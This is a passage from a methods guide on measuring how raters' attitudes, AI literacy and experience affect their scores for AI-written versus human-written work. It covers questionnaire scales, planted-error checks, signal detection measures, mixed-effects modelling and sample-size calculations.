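A single attitude question is quick but imprecise, since a passing mood or a misread word can move the answer. Published scales ask several related questions and average the answers. Their developers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's questions go together. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and higher means more consistent. If *k* is the number of questions and *r* the average correlation between pairs of them, then roughly

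alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

A scale can reach a high alpha because its questions are very similar or because it has many of them. Twelve questions with an average correlation of 0.38 give an alpha of 0.88, while four questions need an average correlation of 0.65 to reach the same value. A high alpha doesn't show that the questions measure what they are meant to measure.

| Scale | What it measures | Items | Alpha | Main weakness in a rating study |
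| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) | Positive and negative views of AI in general | 20 | 0.88 positive, 0.83 negative | Long, and mostly about AI in society |
| AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4) | Overall opinion of AI | 4 | 0.90 (Turkish version) | Mixes opinion with intention to use AI |
| Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) | Self-rated AI skills and confidence | 34 | 0.93 overall, 0.81 to 0.88 for its parts | Very long, and not a test of skill |
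| MAILS as Nakano and colleagues adapted it | Self-rated ability to use AI, detect it and resist its influence | 12 | The original figures may not carry over to the Japanese version | Some items measure things other than skill |

The GAAIS has 12 statements about AI's benefits and eight about its dangers, and people rate their agreement from 1 to 5. The alphas in the table come from its first validation, as reported in *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*. A later study of how people use AI advice, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found alphas of 0.91 and 0.85.

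According to *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, the scale's developers advise against combining its positive and negative halves into one score. Someone who is both thrilled and frightened by AI would get the same total as someone with no feelings about it. Scores are also easy to misread because researchers usually reverse the negative half, so a high score there means few worries.

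Many GAAIS statements have little to do with rating a piece of work. For example, a rater could agree that "Artificial intelligence is used to spy on people" and still have no objection to an AI-written leaflet. Presenting twenty statements about AI just before the rating would also make the study's subject obvious.

The AIAS-4 is easier to fit into a survey because it has only four statements, such as "I think AI technology is positive for humanity". People usually answer on a ten-point scale. The alpha in the table comes from *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence tools in university students*. *The structural pathways from AI attitude to AI literacy among university students* found an alpha of 0.95 with five-point answers. That implies an average correlation of about 0.83 between the statements, so they nearly repeat one another.

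A more serious problem is that the scale covers intentions to use AI as well as its benefits and risks, according to *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*. People who intend to use AI are often using it already, so if a study links higher AIAS-4 scores to a smaller AI gap, experience could explain part of that link. Even so, the AIAS-4, combined with separate questions about use, is probably the better of the two for most rating studies.

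MAILS covers skills rather than opinions. *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* describes its 34 statements, which people rate from 0 to 10, and gives the alphas in the table. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* notes that researchers can use the parts of MAILS separately, which is useful because the whole scale can take up to 20 minutes. The review also found that the scale's developers had not checked the content with the people it was meant for. Five items showed signs of a floor effect, meaning that so many people chose the lowest answer that the item couldn't distinguish between them. *Meta AI literacy scale* offers a ten-item version, with only one or two items for each skill, but calls for more testing of it.

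Nakano and colleagues used 12 statements from MAILS in their disclosure experiment, and participants answered each on a scale from −3 to +3. The average answer was about 0.8 for the six statements on using AI in everyday life, −0.5 for the three on detecting AI and −0.2 for the three on resisting its influence. Participants thought they could use AI fairly well but doubted that they could spot it, a difference that a single literacy score would have hidden.

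Some of these statements also measure something other than literacy. For example, a person who has never used AI could agree completely with "I don't let AI influence me in my everyday decisions". It is unclear which skill went with a smaller loss of trust in the author, because the same coefficient is listed under detecting AI in Nakano's main results and under using AI in the appendix.

### Self-rated and tested knowledge

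Scales like MAILS record what people think they can do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, argues that self-ratings are useful for measuring confidence but that researchers should not treat them as proof of proficiency. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) reports that self-rated and tested AI knowledge often correlate weakly or not at all. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also describes the two kinds of measure as misaligned.

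*The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), a classroom study, gave students six self-rating questions and five multiple-choice questions on subjects such as prompts and fine-tuning. Students who rated themselves higher tended to do worse on the multiple-choice questions, with a correlation of −0.39. The reported p-value of about 0.21 implies only about a dozen students, and the 95% confidence interval for a group that small runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.2. The result is consistent with a weak link between confidence and knowledge, but it can't show that confident students know less.

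The distinction may help explain why Tully, Longoni and Appel found more receptiveness to AI among people who understood it less, while Nakano found more tolerance among people with higher AI literacy. The first finding is about understanding and the second about self-rated ability, so both could be true of the same people. (The studies also measured different reactions, which could be the whole explanation.)

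A test is worth the raters' time only if it covers knowledge that could affect their scores. Knowing how fine-tuning works, for example, won't help raters judge advice about heart medication. To test whether raters can recognise AI text, researchers can use the guesses raters make about the source after scoring. To test domain expertise, researchers can ask a few questions with known answers, such as what the maximum daily dose of a common drug is.

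### When to ask

If researchers ask raters about AI before the rating task, raters may guess what the study is about. Asking afterwards avoids this, but doing the ratings can affect raters' answers, and some raters will have dropped out. Researchers have to choose the order based on which problem would distort their results more.

In Nakano's experiment, the ratings could have affected participants' answers about AI. Participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "I can distinguish if I interact with an AI or a 'real human'" only after the disclosure and the second round of ratings. Some had just discovered that they couldn't tell the difference, which may be one reason the average for detecting AI was below zero. Participants who had been tolerant of the authors may also have described themselves as more comfortable with AI to be consistent.

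Asking about AI use and attitudes at the end of a study can lose respondents. Of the 33 people who began Li and colleagues' six-week coaching study, 13 provided usable data, and only ten of those answered these questions. Eight of the ten used chatbots at least a few times a week and rated their attitude to generative AI between 3 and 5 out of 5. The other two used them less often and rated their attitude 2. With so few people, and with use and attitude so closely linked, the study could not separate the effects of the two. Six weeks with an AI coach may also have changed some participants' attitudes before they were asked.

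Beck and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring attitudes in a separate survey a week before the main task. The ratings could not affect answers that people had already given, and few participants were likely to connect the survey with the task. However, the researchers had attitude scores for only 44% of their participants. Researchers who copy this design also need a way to match each person's two sets of answers, and participants' permission to do so.

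To protect the blinding, Haverals and Martin asked only the 370 people who saw labels how often they used AI writing tools. Of the 369 who gave a valid answer, 21.1% used them daily, 33.9% weekly, 14.6% monthly and 14.4% rarely, while 16.0% had never used them. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the blind group probably had a similar mix.

The blind group was not asked how often they used AI tools, so the researchers could not tell whether frequent users without labels were more or less likely to prefer GPT-4's passages. The groups shown true and swapped labels did answer this question, so the researchers could still compare how frequent and infrequent users reacted to those labels. Asking the blind group after the last comparison would have provided the missing information without affecting any choices. Few people would have left before the end, since the whole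 task took about 17 minutes.

If researchers can't survey raters beforehand, they should ask about AI experience and attitudes at the end of the rating session, after raters have guessed whether AI produced each piece but before they learn whether they were right. The rating task is less likely to change raters' answers about how often they used AI last month than their answers about their opinions of AI, because frequency of use is a matter of fact.

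### When nearly every rater uses AI

Even with good questions about AI use, a study can't compare levels of experience that are missing from its panel. In Wang and colleagues' social-media study, all 18 participants had used AI: 13 (72.2%) used it daily or nearly every day, four used it weekly, and one used it a few times a year. If these people had scored AI and human work, a comparison between frequent and rare users would have depended on one person.

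Suppose, as in the earlier example about quotas, that individual raters' AI gaps have a standard deviation of half a point. A comparison of the one rare user with the other 17 people would have a margin of error of about a full point, larger than most differences researchers look for in rating studies. Researchers using such a panel may report that AI experience made no difference, but they had almost no chance of detecting one. If one in 18 people in the population is a rare user, researchers who recruit at random would need about 1,800 raters to get 100 rare users.

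Readers can also mistake the groups in a study for levels of AI experience. Wang's nine "novice" participants were new to research on social media, but most of them used AI frequently. They agreed with the AI's labels more than the "experienced" participants did.

More detailed questions can recover some variation. "Daily or near daily" covers both a person who asks a chatbot one question each morning and a person who works with AI for eight hours, so splitting the top category helps. Asking whether people have used AI for the specific task can help even more. Nearly all of Wang's 18 participants were frequent users, but only four had used AI for labelling. Four is too few for a firm comparison, but a larger panel with the same proportions would have plenty of people in both groups.

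Researchers can check whether raters' experience with AI varies enough to study by sending the questionnaire to a few dozen potential raters beforehand. If nearly all give the same answer, the researchers can set quotas, drop the question about experience or recruit elsewhere. Haverals and Martin's online participants, for example, had much more varied habits than Wang's.

### Experience with older models

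A rater's experience may be with a very different AI from the one that produced the work. Someone who tried the free version of ChatGPT in 2023 and gave up will remember GPT-3.5, which called an insulin a painkiller in the Hannover study. That person may distrust a newer model's correct answers, or fail to recognise its work because it lacks the old faults. They could also score the work higher because it is better than they expected.

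In Nakano's experiment, 69 comments expressed interest in or admiration for what the AI had done. The people who wrote them rated their ability to use AI at about 1.7 on average, compared with 0.8 for the whole sample. Nakano and colleagues suggest that current models still exceed the expectations of fairly experienced users. However, AI enthusiasts may judge both AI and their own skill more generously.

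The AI-produced work can also come from an older model than the ones raters are used to. Haverals and Martin chose GPT-4 in 2024, when it was among the best models, but collected their ratings between April and June 2025, when it no longer was. In Wang's study, the default model for labelling posts was GPT-3.5, and only seven of the 18 participants switched to a GPT-4 model. Most of the 18 used AI every day, probably in newer versions, so they may have trusted GPT-3.5's labels more than they deserved.

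The questionnaire asks for the tool, the version and the date of last use so that researchers can separate raters who have recently used a comparable model for this kind of work from those who use AI often but have only seen older or weaker models. Many people won't know which version they used, but the date and whether they paid for the tool usually narrow it down. Researchers should also report when the raters answered and which model produced the work, because one year's "experienced users" may have little experience with the next year's models.

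## Using planted errors to separate bias from better judgement

If raters who dislike AI score AI-written leaflets about heart medication lower than other raters do, they may be prejudiced, or they may have noticed wrong doses that the others missed. Asking them why they gave low scores won't help much, because a prejudiced rater can sincerely believe the leaflets were poor.

Researchers can separate bias from better judgement by planting a wrong dose in some of the leaflets. A rater who objects to those leaflets and accepts the correct ones has judged well, while a rater who objects to both equally often has only been suspicious. Most raters probably show a mix of good judgement and suspicion.

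### Checking figures with a known answer

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues is a good example of such a check. Of its 2,784 participants, 1,230 had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier.

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. A figure above each table gave the emissions for one year and one category, "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. Some of the wrong figures came from the wrong year or category, some contained a misread digit, and some broke the rules for which figures count. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half, which made no clear difference to later answers. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of their figures were wrong.

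*Overcorrection* is the share of correct figures that a person rejects, and *undercorrection* is the share of wrong figures that a person accepts. Someone who rejects one of the three correct figures and accepts one of the four wrong ones has an overcorrection rate of 33%, an undercorrection rate of 25% and an accuracy of five out of seven, or 71%.

The sceptics undercorrected less, overcorrected more and were more accurate overall than people favourable to AI. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did, and its link with accuracy remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for those characteristics and for time spent on the task. Participants without attitude scores performed much like those who favoured AI, so an ordinary online panel may miss more errors than its organisers expect.

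Some figures were much harder to judge than others. Participants caught 82% of misread digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure from BlackBerry's report, because recognising it as correct required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

Only three figures were correct, and 79% of people rejected one of them, BlackBerry's. That alone pushes average overcorrection to at least 26%, so much of the overcorrection in this experiment is a reaction to one table that few people understood. A person who rejects whatever they can't follow would reject both that table and the rule-breaking figure without understanding either, and be right only about the second.

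### How the share of errors changes who looks accurate

The sceptics were not necessarily better judges, because four of the seven figures were wrong, which favoured raters inclined to reject figures. A rater who rejected every figure without reading the tables would be right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for one who accepted every figure.

In an invented example, a sceptic flags (marks as wrong) 80% of the wrong items and 20% of the correct ones. An enthusiast flags 60% of the wrong items and 5% of the correct ones. For each of them,

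accuracy = (share of items that are wrong × share of wrong items flagged) + (share of items that are correct × share of correct items accepted).

| Items that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four in seven | 80% | 75% |
| Three in seven | 80% | 80% |
| One in ten | 80% | 91.5% |

The sceptic is more accurate when four of seven items are wrong, but the enthusiast is much more accurate when one in ten is wrong. A difference of one item in seven is enough to remove the sceptic's lead. If real AI output has far fewer errors than the test did, the raters who scored highest on the test may be the least accurate in practice.

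Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Suppose a hospital has 100 leaflets, ten of which give a wrong dose. The sceptic catches eight but rejects 18 sound leaflets. The enthusiast catches six and rejects four or five sound ones. The hospital may well prefer the sceptic, since rechecking a sound leaflet takes a few minutes and a wrong dose can kill someone.

Other experiments also use mostly faulty material. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts in five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. The paper reports missed errors and needless doubts separately, which is more useful than a single accuracy figure because readers can recalculate accuracy for the error rate they expect.

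### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate people's skill at spotting errors from their tendency to suspect them. Psychologists use it when people must decide from imperfect evidence whether something is present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses it for a task close to Beck's, checking information that an AI has extracted.

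The theory assumes that each item gives the rater some evidence that it is wrong. Wrong items usually give more evidence than correct ones, but not always. The rater flags an item as wrong when the evidence passes a threshold, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is how well the rater can tell wrong items from correct ones. Lowering the criterion makes the rater flag more items, both wrong and correct.

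The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong items flagged, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct items flagged. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.20) is −0.84. The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for wrong and correct items. They suit yes-or-no judgements. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) also covers other common tasks.

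The sceptic's sensitivity is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and the criterion is 0. For the enthusiast, *z*(0.60) is 0.253 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645, which gives a sensitivity of 1.90 and a criterion of 0.70. The enthusiast is slightly better at telling wrong items from correct ones but needs more evidence before flagging an item. If the enthusiast kept this sensitivity but had a criterion of 0, they would flag 83% of wrong items and 17% of correct ones, making them 83% accurate whatever the share of items that are wrong. The sceptic therefore does better in the test with four of seven items wrong only because of a lower criterion.

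The sceptics in Beck's experiment flagged more of both kinds of figure, which a lower threshold for flagging would produce even without extra skill. They may also have been better at telling the two kinds apart, but their higher accuracy on those seven items can't establish that.

Another result from the same experiment looks like a change in criterion. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. They flagged fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The extra typing probably made people less willing to object, rather than worse at reading tables.

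A low criterion is not a bias in itself, because the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar point about people advised by an AI: readiness to accept the advice improves their results when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can worsen them when it is less accurate.

People also change their criterion when errors become rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew what share of the images in each block showed cancerous cells. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and they missed a smaller share when such cells were more common. At 10%, majority votes of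 seven students did worse than individuals, because a majority usually repeats a mistake that most people make.

The invented table is therefore too simple, since it keeps both people's flagging rates fixed while the error rate changes. If errors became rare, the sceptic and the enthusiast would probably both flag less of everything, but Beck's experiment doesn't show which of them would change more. To find out how raters behave at a realistic error rate, researchers have to test them at that rate, which takes many more items.

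Using few items also makes high sensitivity hard to measure. A participant who judged all seven of Beck's scored figures correctly would have a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, and *z* is infinite for both. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items for each rate. The rates become 4.5 ÷ 5 = 0.90 and 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125, which gives a sensitivity of 2.43, the highest any participant could score on these figures.

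If a rater catches 80% of 20 wrong items, the margin of error on that rate is still about 18 percentage points, so comparing groups of raters is safer than certifying individual ones.

### Whether the suspicion is aimed at AI

Beck's participants all believed the figures came from an AI. The sceptics might have been just as suspicious of figures from a trainee accountant. Researchers need to plant the same kinds of errors in human work to find out whether raters hold AI work to a different standard.

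Suppose the sceptic from the earlier example also checks leaflets by doctors:

| | AI leaflets | Human leaflets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong leaflets flagged | 80% | 70% |
| Correct leaflets flagged | 20% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Criterion | 0 | 0.33 |

The sceptic is equally good at finding errors in both sets but needs less evidence to fault an AI leaflet. If the two sets have equally serious errors at the same rate, nothing about their accuracy justifies the difference. (The sceptic may still have had a reason for it, such as past experience with a worse AI.)

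Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested the effect of the source by putting different labels on the same error. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had supposedly been given 5 out of 10 by either a colleague or an algorithm. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other. Each teacher then gave a mark.

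When the original mark was too low and was attributed to a colleague, teachers' marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark. They were about 0.3 points further away when the low mark was attributed to an algorithm, after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. When the original mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference. These teachers were therefore more willing to accept an overly harsh mark from an AI than from a colleague, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a general prejudice against AI.

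The extra deference was about 0.49 points among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly, and close to zero among the rest. Goulas and colleagues warn that some subgroup estimates overlap, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. They attribute much of the effect to a belief that the algorithm was competent. But teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both versions, which does not fit that explanation well.

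Every mark in this experiment was wrong, so a teacher who changed every mark without checking it would look like a careful one. The experiment therefore can't measure false alarms or sensitivity. But the list made the error easy to see, which suggests that the label changed teachers' willingness to overrule the mark more than their ability to notice the error.

Habits of AI use may affect sensitivity as well. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, had 639 Chinese undergraduates look for 12 planted errors in an AI-generated report. The students caught 54% on average. Those who tended to hand their judgement over to AI caught fewer, by about half an error for each point on a five-point scale of that tendency. The analysis adjusted for correct passages that students had marked as wrong, so readiness to mark passages as wrong probably doesn't explain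 all of the difference.

Fan and Chang had also randomly assigned the students to different ways of using AI over four rounds of writing. Those who had evaluated and revised whole AI drafts caught 61% of the errors, while those who had worked without AI caught 51%. Students who had used AI to criticise or revise their own drafts did no better than those who had worked without it. Practice at finding faults in AI text seems to help, while other kinds of AI experience may not. However, the test closely resembled what the successful group had practised, and it included no human-written report for comparison.

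### How to plant errors in a rating study

Before planting errors, researchers should have specialists who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote each leaflet check them all and correct the mistakes they find. Otherwise, a rater who notices a mistake that was already there will be counted as raising a false alarm.

Researchers then choose errors that occur in practice, such as a dose in the wrong unit or a drug in the wrong class, and put the same kinds into AI and human leaflets at the same rate. They should include omissions, such as a missing warning about alcohol. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. People may struggle with different errors than AI systems do, but an omission gives them no incorrect text to notice.

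Each leaflet needs a clean version to measure the false-alarm rate and a faulty one to measure the hit rate. Different raters see each version, so nobody can find the error by comparing the two. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems on research papers, uses one clean copy of each paper and three copies with four errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. A single copy with all twelve errors would look less like a real paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, so his results can't distinguish a perceptive reviewer from one that objects to everything.

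Raters may also notice the edit instead of the error. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI model inserted contradictions into papers, and human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences. When comparing sources, it is better to make the smallest change that creates the error, often to a single number or name. It is also better for a person to make the change, because an AI-written error in a human leaflet would make the leaflet partly AI work.

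A pilot shows whether the errors are too easy or too hard to catch. An error that everyone or nobody catches can't separate two groups of raters. Fan and Chang aimed for catch rates between 20% and 80% and rewrote errors if people caught more than 90% or fewer than 10% of that type. The pilot should also compare catch rates for the AI and human leaflets, because the same wrong dose can be easier to spot in a short leaflet than in a long one.

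Raters can first give each leaflet their ordinary score, then mark anything they think is wrong and explain why. Fan and Chang counted an error as caught only if the explanation identified it, so lucky guesses didn't count. But Beck's result about typing corrections is a reason to make reporting no mistakes as much work as reporting one. Raters who find none could write a sentence about what they checked.

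All raters need the same warning about possible mistakes, because a warning that mentions only AI would make them search the AI work harder. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned about possible mistakes later said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. If raters practise with feedback, the mix of practice items also matters. Epping and colleagues found that people missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed them than when a fifth did.

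The scores then show how much each error lowered the rating. Suppose sceptics catch the same share of wrong doses in both sets, but a wrong dose lowers their score by 1.0 point for an AI leaflet and 0.6 for a human one. They are penalising the same error more when AI makes it. If they catch more wrong doses than other raters in both sets, and take off the same amount for AI and human leaflets, their lower scores for faulty leaflets reflect better checking.

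Afterwards, researchers should tell raters which statements were false, especially when the subject is medicine.

### When there is no answer key

Many pieces of work have no errors that researchers can plant convincingly. A research plan, for example, may be weak because its central idea is unlikely to work, and nobody knows that in advance. Researchers can instead carry out some of the plans and see which raters' scores predicted success. They have to choose the plans at random, or at least without regard to the scores, because carrying out only the highly rated plans would not show whether the low scores were fair. Outcomes also depend on luck and on who does the work, so a handful of projects will provide little evidence about any group of raters.

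Independent fact checks give quicker results. Two people who know neither the source nor the scores compare each claim with reference works, and a third settles disagreements. None of the three should also be a rater. In the Hannover study, the evaluators who recognised the chatbot's answers also counted its errors, so their counts aren't an independent test of their scores. Fact-checking works well for doses and citations but poorly for claims that specialists disagree about.

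For code, teaching materials or business plans, an agreed defect list may be the best available standard. Several specialists, including regular AI users and non-users, read each piece without a source label and list its faults. They then vote on one another's entries, and the researchers keep the faults that most of the specialists accept, such as a crash on empty input. As with planted errors, a rater's objections count as hits if they match the list and as false alarms if they don't. However, the list will include any bias the specialists share. If they all dislike the way AI models comment code, for example, "too many comments" will be listed as a defect.

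None of these methods can show whose taste is right. Even if trained writers noticed more planted clichés than general readers did, their low scores would not be more correct, because a reader can notice every cliché and still enjoy the story.

Raters who spot factual errors accurately may still judge style unfairly. A pharmacist may find every wrong dose in both AI and human leaflets and still mark the AI ones down for sounding bland. Patients might find the same wording reassuring, and planted errors can't show whose view of the style is right.

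## Estimating the influence of rater background

Researchers can calculate each rater's AI gap and compare the averages for regular AI users and non-users. If every rater scored the same pieces, this comparison is nearly a complete analysis. A statistical model is useful when some scores are missing, or when users and non-users also differ in their attitudes to AI or their knowledge of the field.

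### Building the model

Suppose raters score AI and human leaflets about heart medication from 1 to 5. The simplest model is

score = item quality + rater severity + error.

*Item quality* is how well a leaflet does with the panel as a whole. *Rater severity* is negative here for a strict rater. *Error* is whatever remains, such as the effect of a misread sentence. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a model like this, with a separate term for each dialogue and each rater. It can't show whether anyone treats AI work differently, because it doesn't include the source. The full model does:

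score = item quality + rater severity + AI effect + (AI effect × experience) + (AI effect × attitude) + (AI effect × expertise) + error.

The *AI effect* applies only to AI leaflets. It is the AI gap for a baseline rater, here a non-user with an average attitude to AI and no medical training. Item quality now means quality relative to other leaflets from the same source, so the AI effect includes any real difference between the AI and human leaflets.

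Each term in brackets is an *interaction*, an adjustment to the AI gap that depends on the rater. For example, the baseline gap might be −0.4, with regular use adding 0.3, each standard deviation of more favourable attitude adding 0.1, and medical training subtracting 0.1. A regular user with no medical training and an attitude one standard deviation above average would then have an expected gap of −0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0. The expected gap for a medically trained non-user with an average attitude would be −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5.

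Two raters with the same background can have different AI gaps, so the model should let the gap vary from rater to rater, as severity does. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model with a random slope. Without the random slope, the model treats 100 scores from one AI user almost as if they came from 100 users.

Differences in how raters react to an AI label matter most in small panels. Butler and colleagues let reviewers differ in severity but not in how they reacted to the label. With 447 reviewers, even a standard deviation of 0.3 in those reactions, on the study's scale, would raise the standard error of the average only from about 0.049 to 0.051. With five reviewers, the same variation would by itself produce a standard error of about 0.13.

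### Why a control for experience is not enough

Researchers sometimes add experience to a model as a *control*, meaning a term of its own with no interaction. This lets AI users score everything higher or lower than non-users, but it still gives both groups the same AI gap. In this invented example, the two groups are equally large:

| | Human leaflets | AI leaflets | AI gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
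| Non-users, actual averages | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Regular users, actual averages | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Non-users, model with a control | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| Regular users, model with a control | 3.9 | 3.7 | −0.2 |

The model with a control correctly shows that users are more generous overall, by 0.4 points. But it puts the AI gap at −0.2 for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. A paper that "controlled for AI experience" in this way hasn't tested whether experience changes the gap. Adding the interaction gives a gap of −0.4 for non-users and an adjustment of +0.4 for users. (The model should keep experience as a separate term too, so that it doesn't mistake users' general generosity for a smaller gap.)

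Chakrabarty and colleagues included such an interaction, between who wrote an excerpt and which group of readers judged it. It was statistically significant for both quality and style, before and after fine-tuning, which is direct evidence that the two groups' preferences differed. Finding a significant preference in only one group would have been much weaker evidence, because the two preferences could still have been about the same size.

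### Why the number of raters limits the test

Experience with AI tools is a trait of the rater, so each rater provides only one example of how a user or non-user behaves. Having a rater score more leaflets makes the estimate of that rater's gap more precise, but we can't use those extra scores to learn how other people with the same background would score.

Suppose individual AI gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and a study compares six users with six non-users. The standard error of the difference between the groups' average gaps is

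0.6 × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 0.346, or about 0.35.

The 95% interval is about ±0.77 points. (For a sample this small, researchers multiply the standard error by 2.23 instead of the usual 1.96.)

That calculation assumes that each rater scores enough leaflets to measure their gap almost exactly. If a rater's individual scores also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard errors are:

| AI leaflets per rater, with as many human ones | Six raters per group | 36 raters per group |
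| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The standard error is 0.35 when 12 raters score 200 leaflets each, and about half that when 72 raters score ten each, even though the total number of scores falls from 2,400 to 720.

The intervals in the fiction experiment show the same pattern. For the quality of prompted text, the odds ratio was 0.13 for MFA readers (95% interval 0.06 to 0.28) and 1.82 for general readers (1.53 to 2.15). On a logarithmic scale, which is standard for odds ratios, the MFA interval is about 4.5 times as wide. That is close to the ratio of 4.3 expected from the number of readers (28 and 516) and well above the 2.5 expected from the number of judgements per pair (3 and 19).

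*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated studies with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, varying the total number of raters from 3 to 75. Power, the chance of detecting a real difference, dropped sharply when there were few raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for how the same rater behaves across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset.

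Researchers can estimate how many raters they need before they recruit. For 80% power,

raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of gaps ÷ difference to detect)².

Detecting a difference of 0.4 points when gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6 requires about 36 raters per group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points requires about 142. The standard deviation can come from a pilot or an earlier study, though a pilot with only a few raters will estimate it poorly.

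Power formulas for AI benchmarks don't show how many raters a study needs to estimate the influence of rater background. The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) relates the smallest detectable difference to the number of questions, which suits tests that compare two AI models. Researchers who used it to plan a comparison of raters could collect enough work to rate but recruit too few raters.

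### What a small panel can show

With six users and six non-users, a study would detect a true difference of 0.4 points only about 18% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore likely whether or not experience matters. If the estimated difference is 0.1 points, for example, the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to +0.87, which is compatible with AI use greatly reducing the penalty or increasing it.

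The occasional significant result also exaggerates the true difference. With this panel, an estimate has to exceed about 0.77 points to be significant, which is nearly twice the true difference in the example. If only significant findings get published, readers will see only exaggerated estimates.

Researchers can argue that experience makes little difference only if their confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude any difference they would care about. If the smallest such difference is 0.2 points, they would need about 70 raters per group, even if the estimated difference were exactly zero.

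Many rating studies are too small to reliably compare two sources of work, and comparing groups of raters is harder. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design at a 2019 conference on language technology was three raters and 100 items. With typical variation, that design could not reliably detect a difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale.

A small panel can still provide good evidence about its own members. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, five admissions officers each scored up to 100 essays for quality and rated, on a six-point scale, how likely it was that AI had written each one. Their quality scores fell by about 0.11 points for each step up that scale, after adjustment for measured quality, the applicant's background and each officer's severity. The standard error of about 0.05 accounted for applicants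 who had more than one essay in the sample, but not for differences in how officers reacted to suspected AI, so the result is less certain for admissions officers in general than for these five.

Five officers would also be far too few to test whether AI experience matters. If their gaps varied as much as in the earlier example, a comparison of two AI users with three non-users would have a 95% interval of about ±1.7 points.

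### Many-facet Rasch measurement

The model above treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Raters may not use the scale that way, especially if nearly everything gets a 4 or 5. Many-facet Rasch measurement avoids the assumption by modelling the chance of each score. It places items, raters and scoring criteria on one common scale. (A *facet* is any part of the rating situation that can affect a score.)

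John Michael Linacre introduced the model in 1989. In Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, he describes raters as independent experts who each have their own severity, rather than as scoring machines. In words, the model is

log(chance of a score ÷ chance of the score one point lower) = item quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − step difficulty.

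*Criterion difficulty* is how hard it is to score well on a criterion such as accuracy or clarity. *Step difficulty* is how hard it is to get from a given score to the next. The model subtracts severity, so strict raters now have positive values. The unit is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds.

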